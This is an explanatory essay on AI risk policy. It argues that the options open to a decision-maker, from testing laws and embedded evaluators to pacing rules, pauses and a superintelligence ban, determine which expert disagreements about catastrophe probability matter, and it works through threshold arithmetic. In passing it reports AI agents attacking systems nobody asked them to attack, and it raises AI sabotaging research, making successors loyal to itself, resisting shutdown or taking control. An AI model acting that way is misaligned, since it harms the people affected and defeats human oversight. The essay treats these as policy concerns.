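# How the available policy options determine which AI risk disagreements matter

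## Why the same disagreement can matter in one decision and not in another

Experts disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance near zero, and a few think catastrophe is almost certain. Governments still have to make decisions about AI, and for some of those decisions it makes no difference which expert is right. One can check this by listing the options open to the decision-maker and asking whether a change of mind about the risk would lead to a different choice.

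Two advisers to a minister might disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, with one putting it at 5% and the other at 50%. The minister only has to decide whether to make companies test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release. The tests cost the companies some money and staff time, and both advisers expect them to catch some problems. Both favour the requirement, since even a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a cheap precaution. Getting the advisers to agree on a figure would not change the minister's decision.

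Suppose the minister could also choose a moratorium, a temporary or permanent halt to developing AI beyond some level of capability. A moratorium that held would remove much more of the risk than testing does. It would also sacrifice much more, because people would wait longer for the medicines, discoveries and economic growth that better AI might bring, or would never get them. The 50% adviser thinks the moratorium is worth it, while the 5% adviser recommends testing alone. Neither has learned anything new about AI, but the minister can no longer follow both. The two policies are equally good at some risk level between 5% and 50%, which the minister can find by simple arithmetic from their benefits and drawbacks.

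*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a plan for a moratorium to halt the race towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The plan would need the cooperation of all the relevant companies and governments, and it is hard to say whether any particular minister could bring about such a moratorium.

### Options, menus and baselines

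The advisers are like two friends about to go for a walk, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 30% and the other at 90%. An umbrella is easy to carry, so they both take one and have no reason to settle their disagreement. If they could just as easily walk tomorrow, the friend at 90% would want to wait and the friend at 30% would want to go now, so they would have a reason to settle it.

An *option* is something that a named actor could decide to do. The friends can decide to take an umbrella, but they can't decide that the day will stay dry. Similarly, proposing a treaty to stop the world from building dangerous AI is an option for the minister, even though the attempt might fail. "The world stops building dangerous AI" is not an option, because no single actor can decide it. The *menu* is the full set of options open to a decision-maker at a given time. The friends' menu was to take an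 umbrella or not, until one of them thought of going tomorrow instead.

The *baseline* is what happens if the decision-maker takes none of the other options, which for the friends means walking without an umbrella. A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe under the baseline. A probability that doesn't assume the baseline can mislead badly. Someone who always carries an umbrella might truthfully put their chance of getting soaked at 2%, but that figure assumes they have the umbrella, so it isn't a reason to leave it at home.

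A reader made the same point about asteroids in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it and might succeed. That lowers the chance of extinction by asteroid, but the lower figure is not a reason to do without a defence. The commenter doubted that AI has a comparable no-defence baseline, because companies already work on keeping their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and concluded that probabilities are useless here.

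That conclusion seems too strong. A baseline can include precautions if the people giving the estimate say which ones they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, does this with a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. The scenario is rough, but readers can at least tell what the estimates assume.

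A disagreement is *decision-relevant* if settling it would change which option on the menu the decision-maker chooses. Otherwise it is *moot*, however large. The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it matters. The advisers at 5% and 50% are 45 percentage points apart, but both favor the testing law. A third adviser who thinks there is no risk would see no point in the law and advise against it, despite being only five points from the adviser at 5%.

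People may have long disagreed about whether "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, is worth discussing because they have different options in mind. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the same safety projects deserve support whether the figure is 1% or 99%, so there is little to gain from pinning it down. Someone who works on setting priorities replied that a credible figure would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk. The reply cited decisions about budgets, how long companies should spend on safety testing before a release, and whether to race rivals to advanced AI. Both could be right, because someone deciding whether to race needs to consider the figure even if someone choosing among safety projects may be able to ignore it.

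### How far apart the experts are

Real groups differ about as much as the advisers at 5% and 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median was 5% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question in a 2023 survey, and between 40% and 60% among the audience at a public event at Harvard University. The comparison is not evidence of which group is right, because the audience had chosen to come, the question had changed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys.

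Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) lists several of them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess and thinks the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, too, told CNN that anyone who offers a number is "really just making a wild guess".

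Larger panels tend to give lower figures. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will lead to the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same experts gave both figures, so the gap reflects two possible futures, not disagreement between people.

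Some of the remaining spread is not real disagreement either, because people are estimating different events. As Axios noted, "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting as catastrophic any harm that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Their experts put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years under business as usual. That estimate is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 1% by 2030 for its much deadlier event, even with rapid progress.

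Estimates also come with conditions that are easily lost when people repeat them. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported a much-repeated figure from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger called current risks low and put the future chance of AI killing all humans at 10% without proper safeguards. The 10% is therefore a baseline that assumes those safeguards are missing. Repeating it as a plain forecast leaves out the condition a decision-maker most needs, since a government might be deciding about safeguards.

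Even so, much real disagreement remains, but it doesn't always carry over to what people think should be done. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, the pattern fits the example of the two advisers. Being concerned requires little of researchers, so people with very different views of the danger can recommend it.

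### What a reader can learn from a risk assessment

Most decision-makers meet these disagreements in scientific assessments, not in surveys or news stories. In a scientific assessment of AI risk, a group of experts weighs the published research and sets out what researchers know and where they disagree. The intended readers are mainly people with decisions to make, such as ministers, civil servants and regulators, though companies and campaign groups read assessments too. The writers often refrain from recommending policies, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They do so sensibly, because governments that want quite different policies can then all accept the same account of the evidence.

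Writers who avoid recommending a policy option sometimes don't name the options either. Suppose a chapter describes three disputes among experts: whether the risk is 5% or 50%, whether the main danger is people misusing AI or AI escaping human control, and how many years remain before AI can do most jobs. A regulator who can only write testing rules has little use for the first dispute, but the second matters because it bears on what the tests should look for. A diplomat preparing talks on a moratorium needs the first. Unless the chapter names the options, neither reader will be able to tell from it which dispute to follow up, however accurately it describes all three.

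Readers probably make their own assumptions about which policies are possible, without noticing. Someone who assumes a moratorium could never happen will see the dispute over whether the risk is 5% or 50% as academic, while someone who thinks a moratorium is achievable will see it as the most important part of the document. The two may then argue about how seriously to take the risk estimates, when their real disagreement is about what governments can do.

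Vague options cause a milder form of the same trouble. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to consider both business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations", which they described only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% under business as usual to about 12% with the mitigations. A minister would want to know how to achieve such a large drop, but the experts' answers don't show which policies would do it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages of policy. They say they kept the description short because they feared that specific figures, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. That fear is reasonable, but with so short a description, an expert who answered 5% and another who answered 20% may have agreed entirely about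 AI and pictured different laws.

### Moot disagreements and disputes about other things

A disagreement that is moot for one set of policy options may still be worth studying. The two advisers may be so far apart because they have different ideas of how AI systems come to behave as they do, and it would be good to know which of them is right, if either. Other decisions may also depend on the answer. An official dividing a research budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness might need to know whether 5% or 50% is nearer the truth, even though the minister considering the testing law does not.

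Part of a dispute can also affect the details of an option that everyone supports. Field found that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People from both camps could support a testing law. But a test designer who sees AI as a tool would mostly check what a malicious user could do with a model, while one who sees it as an agent would also check whether the model resists attempts to switch it off. If the testing budget covers only one of these checks, the disagreement between the camps affects the decision even where the risk figure does not.

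Advisers also disagree about things other than risk. Two advisers who both put the risk at 20% may still disagree about a moratorium because of their values. One may care most about people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for medicines that AI might have delivered, while the other may give great weight to future generations. Or they may share values but disagree about whether a moratorium would hold, since a country could cheat. We can apply the same test to each of these disputes by holding the available options and the adviser's other judgements fixed, replacing the disputed judgement with its rival, and checking whether the best option changes.

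It can be hard to tell which sort of dispute is going on. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher describes hearing colleagues dismiss AI risk and not knowing whether they think the risk is negligible or think it is acceptable to ignore a risk that is not negligible. New evidence about AI might change the mind of someone who thinks the risk is negligible, but not of someone who already accepts that the risk is real and sees no need to act on it.

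Judgements about how well an option works can matter as much as the risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates too unreliable to guide policy, since forecasters have no comparable past event, no good theory and no track record on such questions. They want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase existential risk. If they are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the 50% adviser should stop supporting the moratorium, even if the adviser's risk estimate stays at 50%.

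Distrust of risk forecasts is not enough to justify a government's decision to reject a moratorium. Once a moratorium is available, rejecting it is also a choice, and a good one only if the risk is low enough or the moratorium would work badly enough. One reader of the essay told Narayanan and Kapoor that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

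## Writing down the options that are available

Whether a moratorium is available depends on who is deciding and when. A president might be able to halt AI development at home but not abroad, and might be able to do next year what is out of reach this year. Before working out which disagreements matter, it helps to write down what one particular decision-maker could do at one particular time. This takes four steps:

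1. Name the decision-maker and the date.
2. Describe the baseline, including any precautions already in place.
3. List the options from the mildest to the strongest.
4. Ask three questions about each option. Is it technically possible? Does someone have the authority to do it? Could anyone check whether people comply?

The decision-maker can't be "society" or "the world", because neither makes decisions. The head of an AI company can delay the company's next model but not a rival's. The US Congress can pass a law that binds companies in the United States but has much less power over companies in China. The date matters because people's prospects change. A senator who wants strict AI rules probably has a better chance of passing them from January 2027, when, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

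Listing the options in order of strength makes gaps easy to spot. If a list contains only a testing law and a moratorium, people who find the first too weak and the second too drastic may conclude that no sensible option exists. Most of the proposals from 2026 fall between the two.

A law requiring companies to prove that their models could never cause harm would fail the first of the three questions, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof. A law requiring them to test for specific dangerous abilities would pass, since several companies already run such tests.

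An option passes the authority test if the decision-maker has the power to choose it, whether or not they are willing to. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control. The ban still belongs on Congress's list because Congress has the power to pass it, and the list is meant to help with questions like whether it should. If advisers drop every option the decision-maker seems unlikely to choose, the list will contain only what the decision-maker already wanted. Sanders has one of the Senate's hundred votes, so his own list would include campaigning for a ban but not enacting one.

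The third test is whether anyone could tell if people were breaking the rule. Suppose a law banned companies from using their newest AI models to do AI research. That work happens on a company's own computers, so outside officials would have little idea whether the company was obeying. The law would be much easier to enforce if inspectors worked inside the company.

An option that fails a test should often be rewritten as something the decision-maker can do, rather than dropped. If nobody can yet check compliance with a rule, the decision-maker can fund research into ways of checking. If someone else has the authority to act, the decision-maker can try to persuade them.

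### Trying for a treaty

An option has to be something the decision-maker can choose to do, so a president's list should include "try to get a treaty" rather than "have a treaty". The list should also give the chance that the attempt succeeds and the consequences if it fails.

A failed attempt at a treaty could take up a year of officials' time, and Congress might put off passing a domestic law until the talks finished. If the country slowed its own companies as a sign of good faith, foreign rivals might catch up. But even failed talks might produce something useful, such as a smaller agreement or a method of inspection. A treaty could also fail after countries sign it, if one of them secretly breaks it. That could be worse than having no treaty, because the honest countries would have stopped while the cheat went on.

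Listing the option as "have a treaty" makes it look better than it is, because that wording leaves out the ways an attempt to get one could fail. Leaving the treaty off because talks might fail is also a mistake, since it treats a small chance as no chance. A testing law might fail too, if the tests missed something important, but that isn't a reason to leave it off. The smaller the chance of success, the higher the risk from AI usually has to be before the attempt is worth making.

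The options should also include more than one possible treaty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's ranking of possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, followed by an agreement on testing models before release, and then a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. These should be separate options because their chances of success differ, and a president might reasonably try for the first while thinking the third hopeless.

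### How the menu grew in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei was mainly asking for tests. He complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The essay called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei thought stricter rules might become necessary later.

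The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the most advanced AI, but they did not call for a slowdown. They reasoned that AI may soon do most AI research itself, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

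About a week later the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. The proposal acknowledges that it was produced in a week, but it is far more detailed than the employees' statement and includes percentages and ways to detect cheating.

In September, Amodei went further than in June, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei's mind had changed because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in an incident involving OpenAI, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, then coordination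 with authoritarian governments.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the other industry leaders who backed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it. The leaders' support makes an agreement between companies more likely, though competition law could still be an obstacle, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government help. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

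The Sanders bill added the strongest option that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Once Sanders and Casar had written the idea into a bill, members of Congress could vote on it, amend it or copy parts of it.

President Trump took a much milder course on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal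 requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Two more proposals came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

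### The options in December 2026

Suppose the US Congress is choosing a policy in December 2026. If it passes no new AI law, some precautions will still be in place. In June, President Trump issued an order on advanced AI models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). Some states have their own AI laws, and the companies have made promises under the accord. Separately, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model, meaning one that advances the state of the art, for research aimed at making later models more capable. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

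Companies could abandon many of these precautions at any time. Parekh notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anyone who estimates the risk under this baseline should therefore say whether they expect the companies to keep their promises. Two experts who agree completely about how dangerous the technology is might estimate 10% and 20% because the first thinks the promises will probably hold and the second thinks they probably won't.

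The table lists the main options beyond the baseline, roughly from the mildest to the strongest. The details of Amodei's proposals follow Parekh's summary.

| Option | Who proposes it | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | Amodei | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, report serious incidents, and let the government or licensed outsiders test their models |
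| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, with support from Altman | Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's |
| Limit on AI improving itself | Amodei | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Cap on the models used for AI research | AI Futures Project | Companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months |
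| Minimum shares of computing power | AI Futures Project | Companies spend, for example, at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish |
| Capability limits | Amodei; Altman and Brockman | Companies go beyond each level of capability only with adequate safeguards |
| Maximum-risk rule | AI Futures Project | Each company keeps the risk it creates below a set figure, such as 1% a month |
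| Temporary pause | AI Futures Project; Sanders and Casar | Companies stop improving their most advanced models until rules are ready |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Nobody develops or deploys AI above a defined level |

The two mildest options are incremental measures, meaning they cost little and do not change the pace of development. Amodei's version of testing is an exception, because the testers could block a release or even stop training inside a company. Two advisers who both favour "testing" may therefore want quite different laws.

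Embedded evaluators would work inside AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. They would also make it possible to check compliance with many of the stronger options, because a rule about how a company uses its computers can't be enforced unless someone can see what it is doing. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

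The limit on AI improving itself and the cap on the models used for AI research are the same rule with different waiting times. Both address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build better ones still. A waiting period interrupts this process by delaying the newest model's work on its successor. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days that Anthropic adopted with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, and attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

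A longer wait has two further advantages, according to the project. It delays the moment when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage AI research or make the next model loyal to itself. It also means that the public would probably get to use a model before the company used it for research, which gives everyone else time to adapt. The difficulty is deciding what counts as AI research, which evaluators would have to judge by looking at what a model was doing. Exceptions for safety work would be useful, but companies might exploit them, in which case the project would scrap them.

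Compliance with a rule on computing power (compute) is easier to measure. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company would use only 5% of its compute to make its models more capable and 70% to serve customers, which would let it keep earning money. Companies might try to get around this by having customers generate training data, so they would also have to agree not to buy data made by outside AI systems or train on their customers' data.

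The remaining 25% would go to safety research. Because much research improves both safety and capability, the project would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to build better models would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the findings. The project would start with a share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the publishing rules worked.

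A maximum-risk rule limits each company's risk rather than its speed. Independent assessors would study each company from the inside and estimate the chance that its work over the coming months would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from people. The government would average the estimates for each company and require the result to stay below a set limit. A careful company could then move faster than a careless one.

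The AI Futures Project illustrates the rule with a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each company, which is still enormous. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them caused the catastrophe would be about 42%. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The project chose 1% because it assumed the risk at full speed would be 75% and the United States could cut it to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

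A maximum-risk rule depends on the risk estimates more directly than the other options do. A company can follow a nine-month waiting rule even if experts can't agree whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but nobody can enforce a maximum-risk rule without settling on a number. The project admits that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use such a subjective rule to punish a company it disliked.

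A strong policy can be easier to enforce than a weaker one. The AI Futures Project considers a temporary pause the simplest of its proposals, because the government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Inspectors would only have to check that they did. Companies could still store up training data for later, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, but they couldn't train a new frontier model. The project suggests starting with a pause while officials prepare the more complicated rules. Someone who ruled out the strongest options first, assuming they were the least practical, would lose one of the easiest to enforce.

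A permanent ban is harder to check, because officials have to decide what it covers. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from the same office also mentions systems with dangerous abilities such as overriding shutdown commands. Today's best models already do better than most people at many tasks, so a regulator would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is before anyone could tell which models were illegal. That decision matters a lot because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti reported.

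### Is a moratorium available?

The pause and the ban are both moratoriums, and people disagree about whether either is possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could make its companies slow down now, with almost no preparation. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, say the world does not yet have the tools to slow progress across all the leading companies.

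Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask who would stop. A single company can stop, as Anthropic has shown on a small scale by delaying its next model, but its competitors would carry on. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

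The US government could stop all of those companies at once, though some measures might need a vote in Congress. It could not stop China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take around a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal by copying American models and methods. A halt in the United States alone looks possible, but it would probably have to end after about a year for the country to stay ahead. The project thinks that even this much time could reduce the risk substantially if people used it well.

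A halt in several countries could last for years or decades, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it. Each would want to be sure that the other was not training models in a hidden data centre. The AI Futures Project warns that countries acting without preparation might need to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. With preparation, they might be able to adapt the chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones.

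For this reason, some people think governments should start preparing now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group behind the 2025 plan for a moratorium, wants governments to build what it calls an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls needed to halt dangerous AI development. The institute wants governments to use the switch, but they could build it before deciding whether to use it, and people who disagree about the risk could support that for different reasons. A president who can't yet choose an international halt can still choose to build the off switch, so it belongs on the list as a separate option.

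Others fear that waiting will close off the option. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. If Miotti is right, a list made in 2028 might include fewer strong options than one made in 2026.

### "We can't" and "we shouldn't"

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" means nobody could bring a pause about, while "undesirable" means it would be a bad idea even if somebody could. Only the second claim depends much on how dangerous AI is, because a pause that is unwise at a risk of 5% might be wise at 50%.

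Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. The second and third are reasons why a pause would be undesirable. The first is partly a worry about feasibility, that authoritarian governments would refuse to stop or would cheat, and partly a judgement that it would be worse for them to build advanced AI first than for a democratic country to build it and risk a catastrophe. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. So stopping is feasible for Anthropic itself, and it continues because it judges the risk to be manageable.

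Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says that Amodei's position depends on believing that careful work and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He and Amodei may well also disagree about how feasible a pause is, but much of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be if companies were careful.

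The same confusion could easily arise in a minister's briefing. Suppose a civil servant writes that "a moratorium is not realistic". The adviser who puts the risk at 50% may stop arguing for one, thinking it impossible. But the civil servant may only have meant that a moratorium would not be worthwhile for a 5% risk. The civil servant would then have settled the dispute in favour of the adviser who puts the risk at 5%, without the minister knowing that the advisers disagreed.

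People who call an option unrealistic may mean that it isn't feasible or that the risk doesn't justify it. A simple way to tell is to ask whether they would still call it unrealistic if they thought catastrophe was almost certain. Someone who answers that China would still refuse to sign an agreement is making a claim about feasibility, while someone who answers that we would then have to stop was making a claim about risk.

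The answer won't always be this clear, because whether an option is feasible can depend on what people believe about the risk. If leaders thought disaster was likely, their governments would probably try harder to agree on a treaty, which would raise the chance of getting one. The decision-maker can handle this by judging separately how large the risk is and how large other governments think it is. A president might privately put the risk at 50% and still doubt that a treaty is possible, because other leaders put it at 1%.

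The AI Futures Project says that the US government could require companies to slow down today, but its members disagree about whether the government should order an aggressive slowdown now. Some think a slowdown like this would clearly do good on balance, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good, partly because they disagree about how soon AI will be able to do all programming work.

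## Finding the risk level at which each option becomes the best choice

How high the risk has to be before a stronger option is worth its drawbacks depends on how large each option's drawbacks are and how much of the risk each one removes. Given judgements of both, a little algebra gives the *threshold*, the risk estimate at which two options are equally good. The stronger option is the better choice only when the risk is above the threshold.

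### The threshold rule

Comparing the harm done by an option with the harm of a catastrophe requires putting both on the same scale. If the catastrophe is set at 100, an option rated 8 is 8% as bad, whether the harm is lost income, delayed medicines or the loss of anything else people value. Choosing the 8 is a hard value judgement, but a minister who accepts or rejects a moratorium makes a judgement of this kind anyway, if only implicitly.

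Call the risk estimate p. If an option costs c and cuts the risk by a fraction r, the chance of catastrophe falls to (1 − r) × p. The option's *expected loss* is its cost plus 100 times the remaining chance of catastrophe:

expected loss = c + (1 − r) × 100p

The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Weak options do well when p is small, because they cost little. As p grows, their expected losses climb faster than those of strong options, so a strong option may eventually overtake them. Two options tie when their expected losses are equal, which happens at

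p = (difference in c) / (100 × difference in r)

The threshold is the extra cost of the stronger option divided by the extra harm it would prevent if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. It doubles if the extra cost doubles or if the extra harm prevented halves.

Doctors reason in the same way. Suppose an untreated infection is 20 times as bad as the side effects of a drug that always cures it. A doctor should prescribe the drug whenever the chance of infection is above 1 in 20, and does not need to know whether it is 30% or 90%. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the idea to a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the chance of disease is below a lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher one. The test is worth its risks and errors only between the two thresholds.

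The thresholds in medicine depend on how good and how risky the test and the treatment are, not on how likely a particular patient is to be ill. The same is true of AI policy. Two advisers who disagree completely about p can still agree on the threshold and can then tell whether their disagreement matters.

### Three options worked through

Suppose the minister from the earlier example has three options, leaving aside pacing. The baseline costs nothing and removes none of the risk. Incremental measures, such as testing and reporting, cost 0.2 and cut the risk by 10%. A moratorium costs 8 and cuts it by 60%. These numbers are only illustrative.

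| Option | Cost | Cut in risk | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0% | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Incremental measures | 0.2 | 10% | 1.1 | 4.7 | 45.2 |
| Moratorium | 8 | 60% | 8.4 | 10 | 28 |

Incremental measures tie with the baseline at a risk of 0.2 / (100 × 0.1), or 2%. The moratorium ties with incremental measures at a risk of 7.8 / (100 × 0.5), or 15.6%. The minister should therefore do nothing new if the risk is below 2%, adopt incremental measures if it is between 2% and 15.6%, and adopt the moratorium if it is above 15.6%.

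As before, the disagreement between the advisers at 5% and 50% matters only if the moratorium is available. The adviser at 50% expects it to reduce the loss from 45.2 to 28, while the adviser at 5% expects it to increase the loss from 4.7 to 10. A disagreement between 1% and 5% matters whether or not the moratorium is available, because acting is better than doing nothing only when the risk is above 2%.

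An option is the best choice only if it beats every alternative, not just the baseline. The moratorium beats the baseline at any risk above 13.3%, but at 14% incremental measures are better than both. At that risk, the expected loss is 14 for the baseline, 13.6 for the moratorium and 12.8 for incremental measures. People who argue for a strong policy by describing how bad it would be to do nothing often fail to compare it with the other options.

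The illustrative numbers could be quite wrong without changing the result for the two advisers. If the moratorium cost only 4, the threshold would fall to 7.6%, and if it cut the risk by only 30%, the threshold would rise to 39%. Both figures still lie between the advisers' risk estimates of 5% and 50%. The adviser at 50% would reject the moratorium at a cost of 8 only if it removed less than about 26% of the risk. The adviser at 5% would accept it only if it cost less than 2.7. Errors in the numbers could much more easily change the best choice for an adviser at 20%, who therefore has more reason to ask how well a moratorium would work.

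### When the attempt might fail

The same arithmetic works when the minister can only try for a moratorium. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and that a failed attempt costs an extra 1 but leaves the incremental measures in place. The expected loss is 8 + 40p after a success and 1.2 + 90p after a failure. Weighting these by their chances gives

0.3 × (8 + 40p) + 0.7 × (1.2 + 90p) = 3.24 + 75p

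Incremental measures alone have an expected loss of 0.2 + 90p. Trying for a moratorium has the same expected loss when 15p equals 3.04, so the risk level above which it is the better choice rises from 15.6% to 20.3%. Someone who puts the risk at 18% would choose a moratorium if it were certain to happen, but shouldn't try for one.

This rise comes entirely from the cost of failure. If failure cost nothing, the threshold would stay at 15.6% whether the chance of success was 30% or 3%, because the attempt would be worth making whenever success was worth having. A low chance of success is therefore a weak objection without an estimate of what failure would cost. If failure costs 1, the threshold is about 34% when the chance of success is 10%, and about 54% when it is 5%. The adviser who puts the risk at 50% should therefore support the attempt unless its chance of success is below roughly 5.5%.

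If a failed attempt also left the country without incremental measures, the threshold would be 36%. Advisers who disagree about how bad failure would be, or how likely it is, would learn more from consulting diplomats than from another survey of AI researchers.

### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

Economists and philosophers have calculated thresholds for AI from more realistic assumptions. Most of them ask how high the risk must be before we should give up advanced AI altogether, which is a starker question than the minister's.

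*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a simple model in which advanced AI makes people's consumption (their spending on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. Economists usually value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. A person there consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

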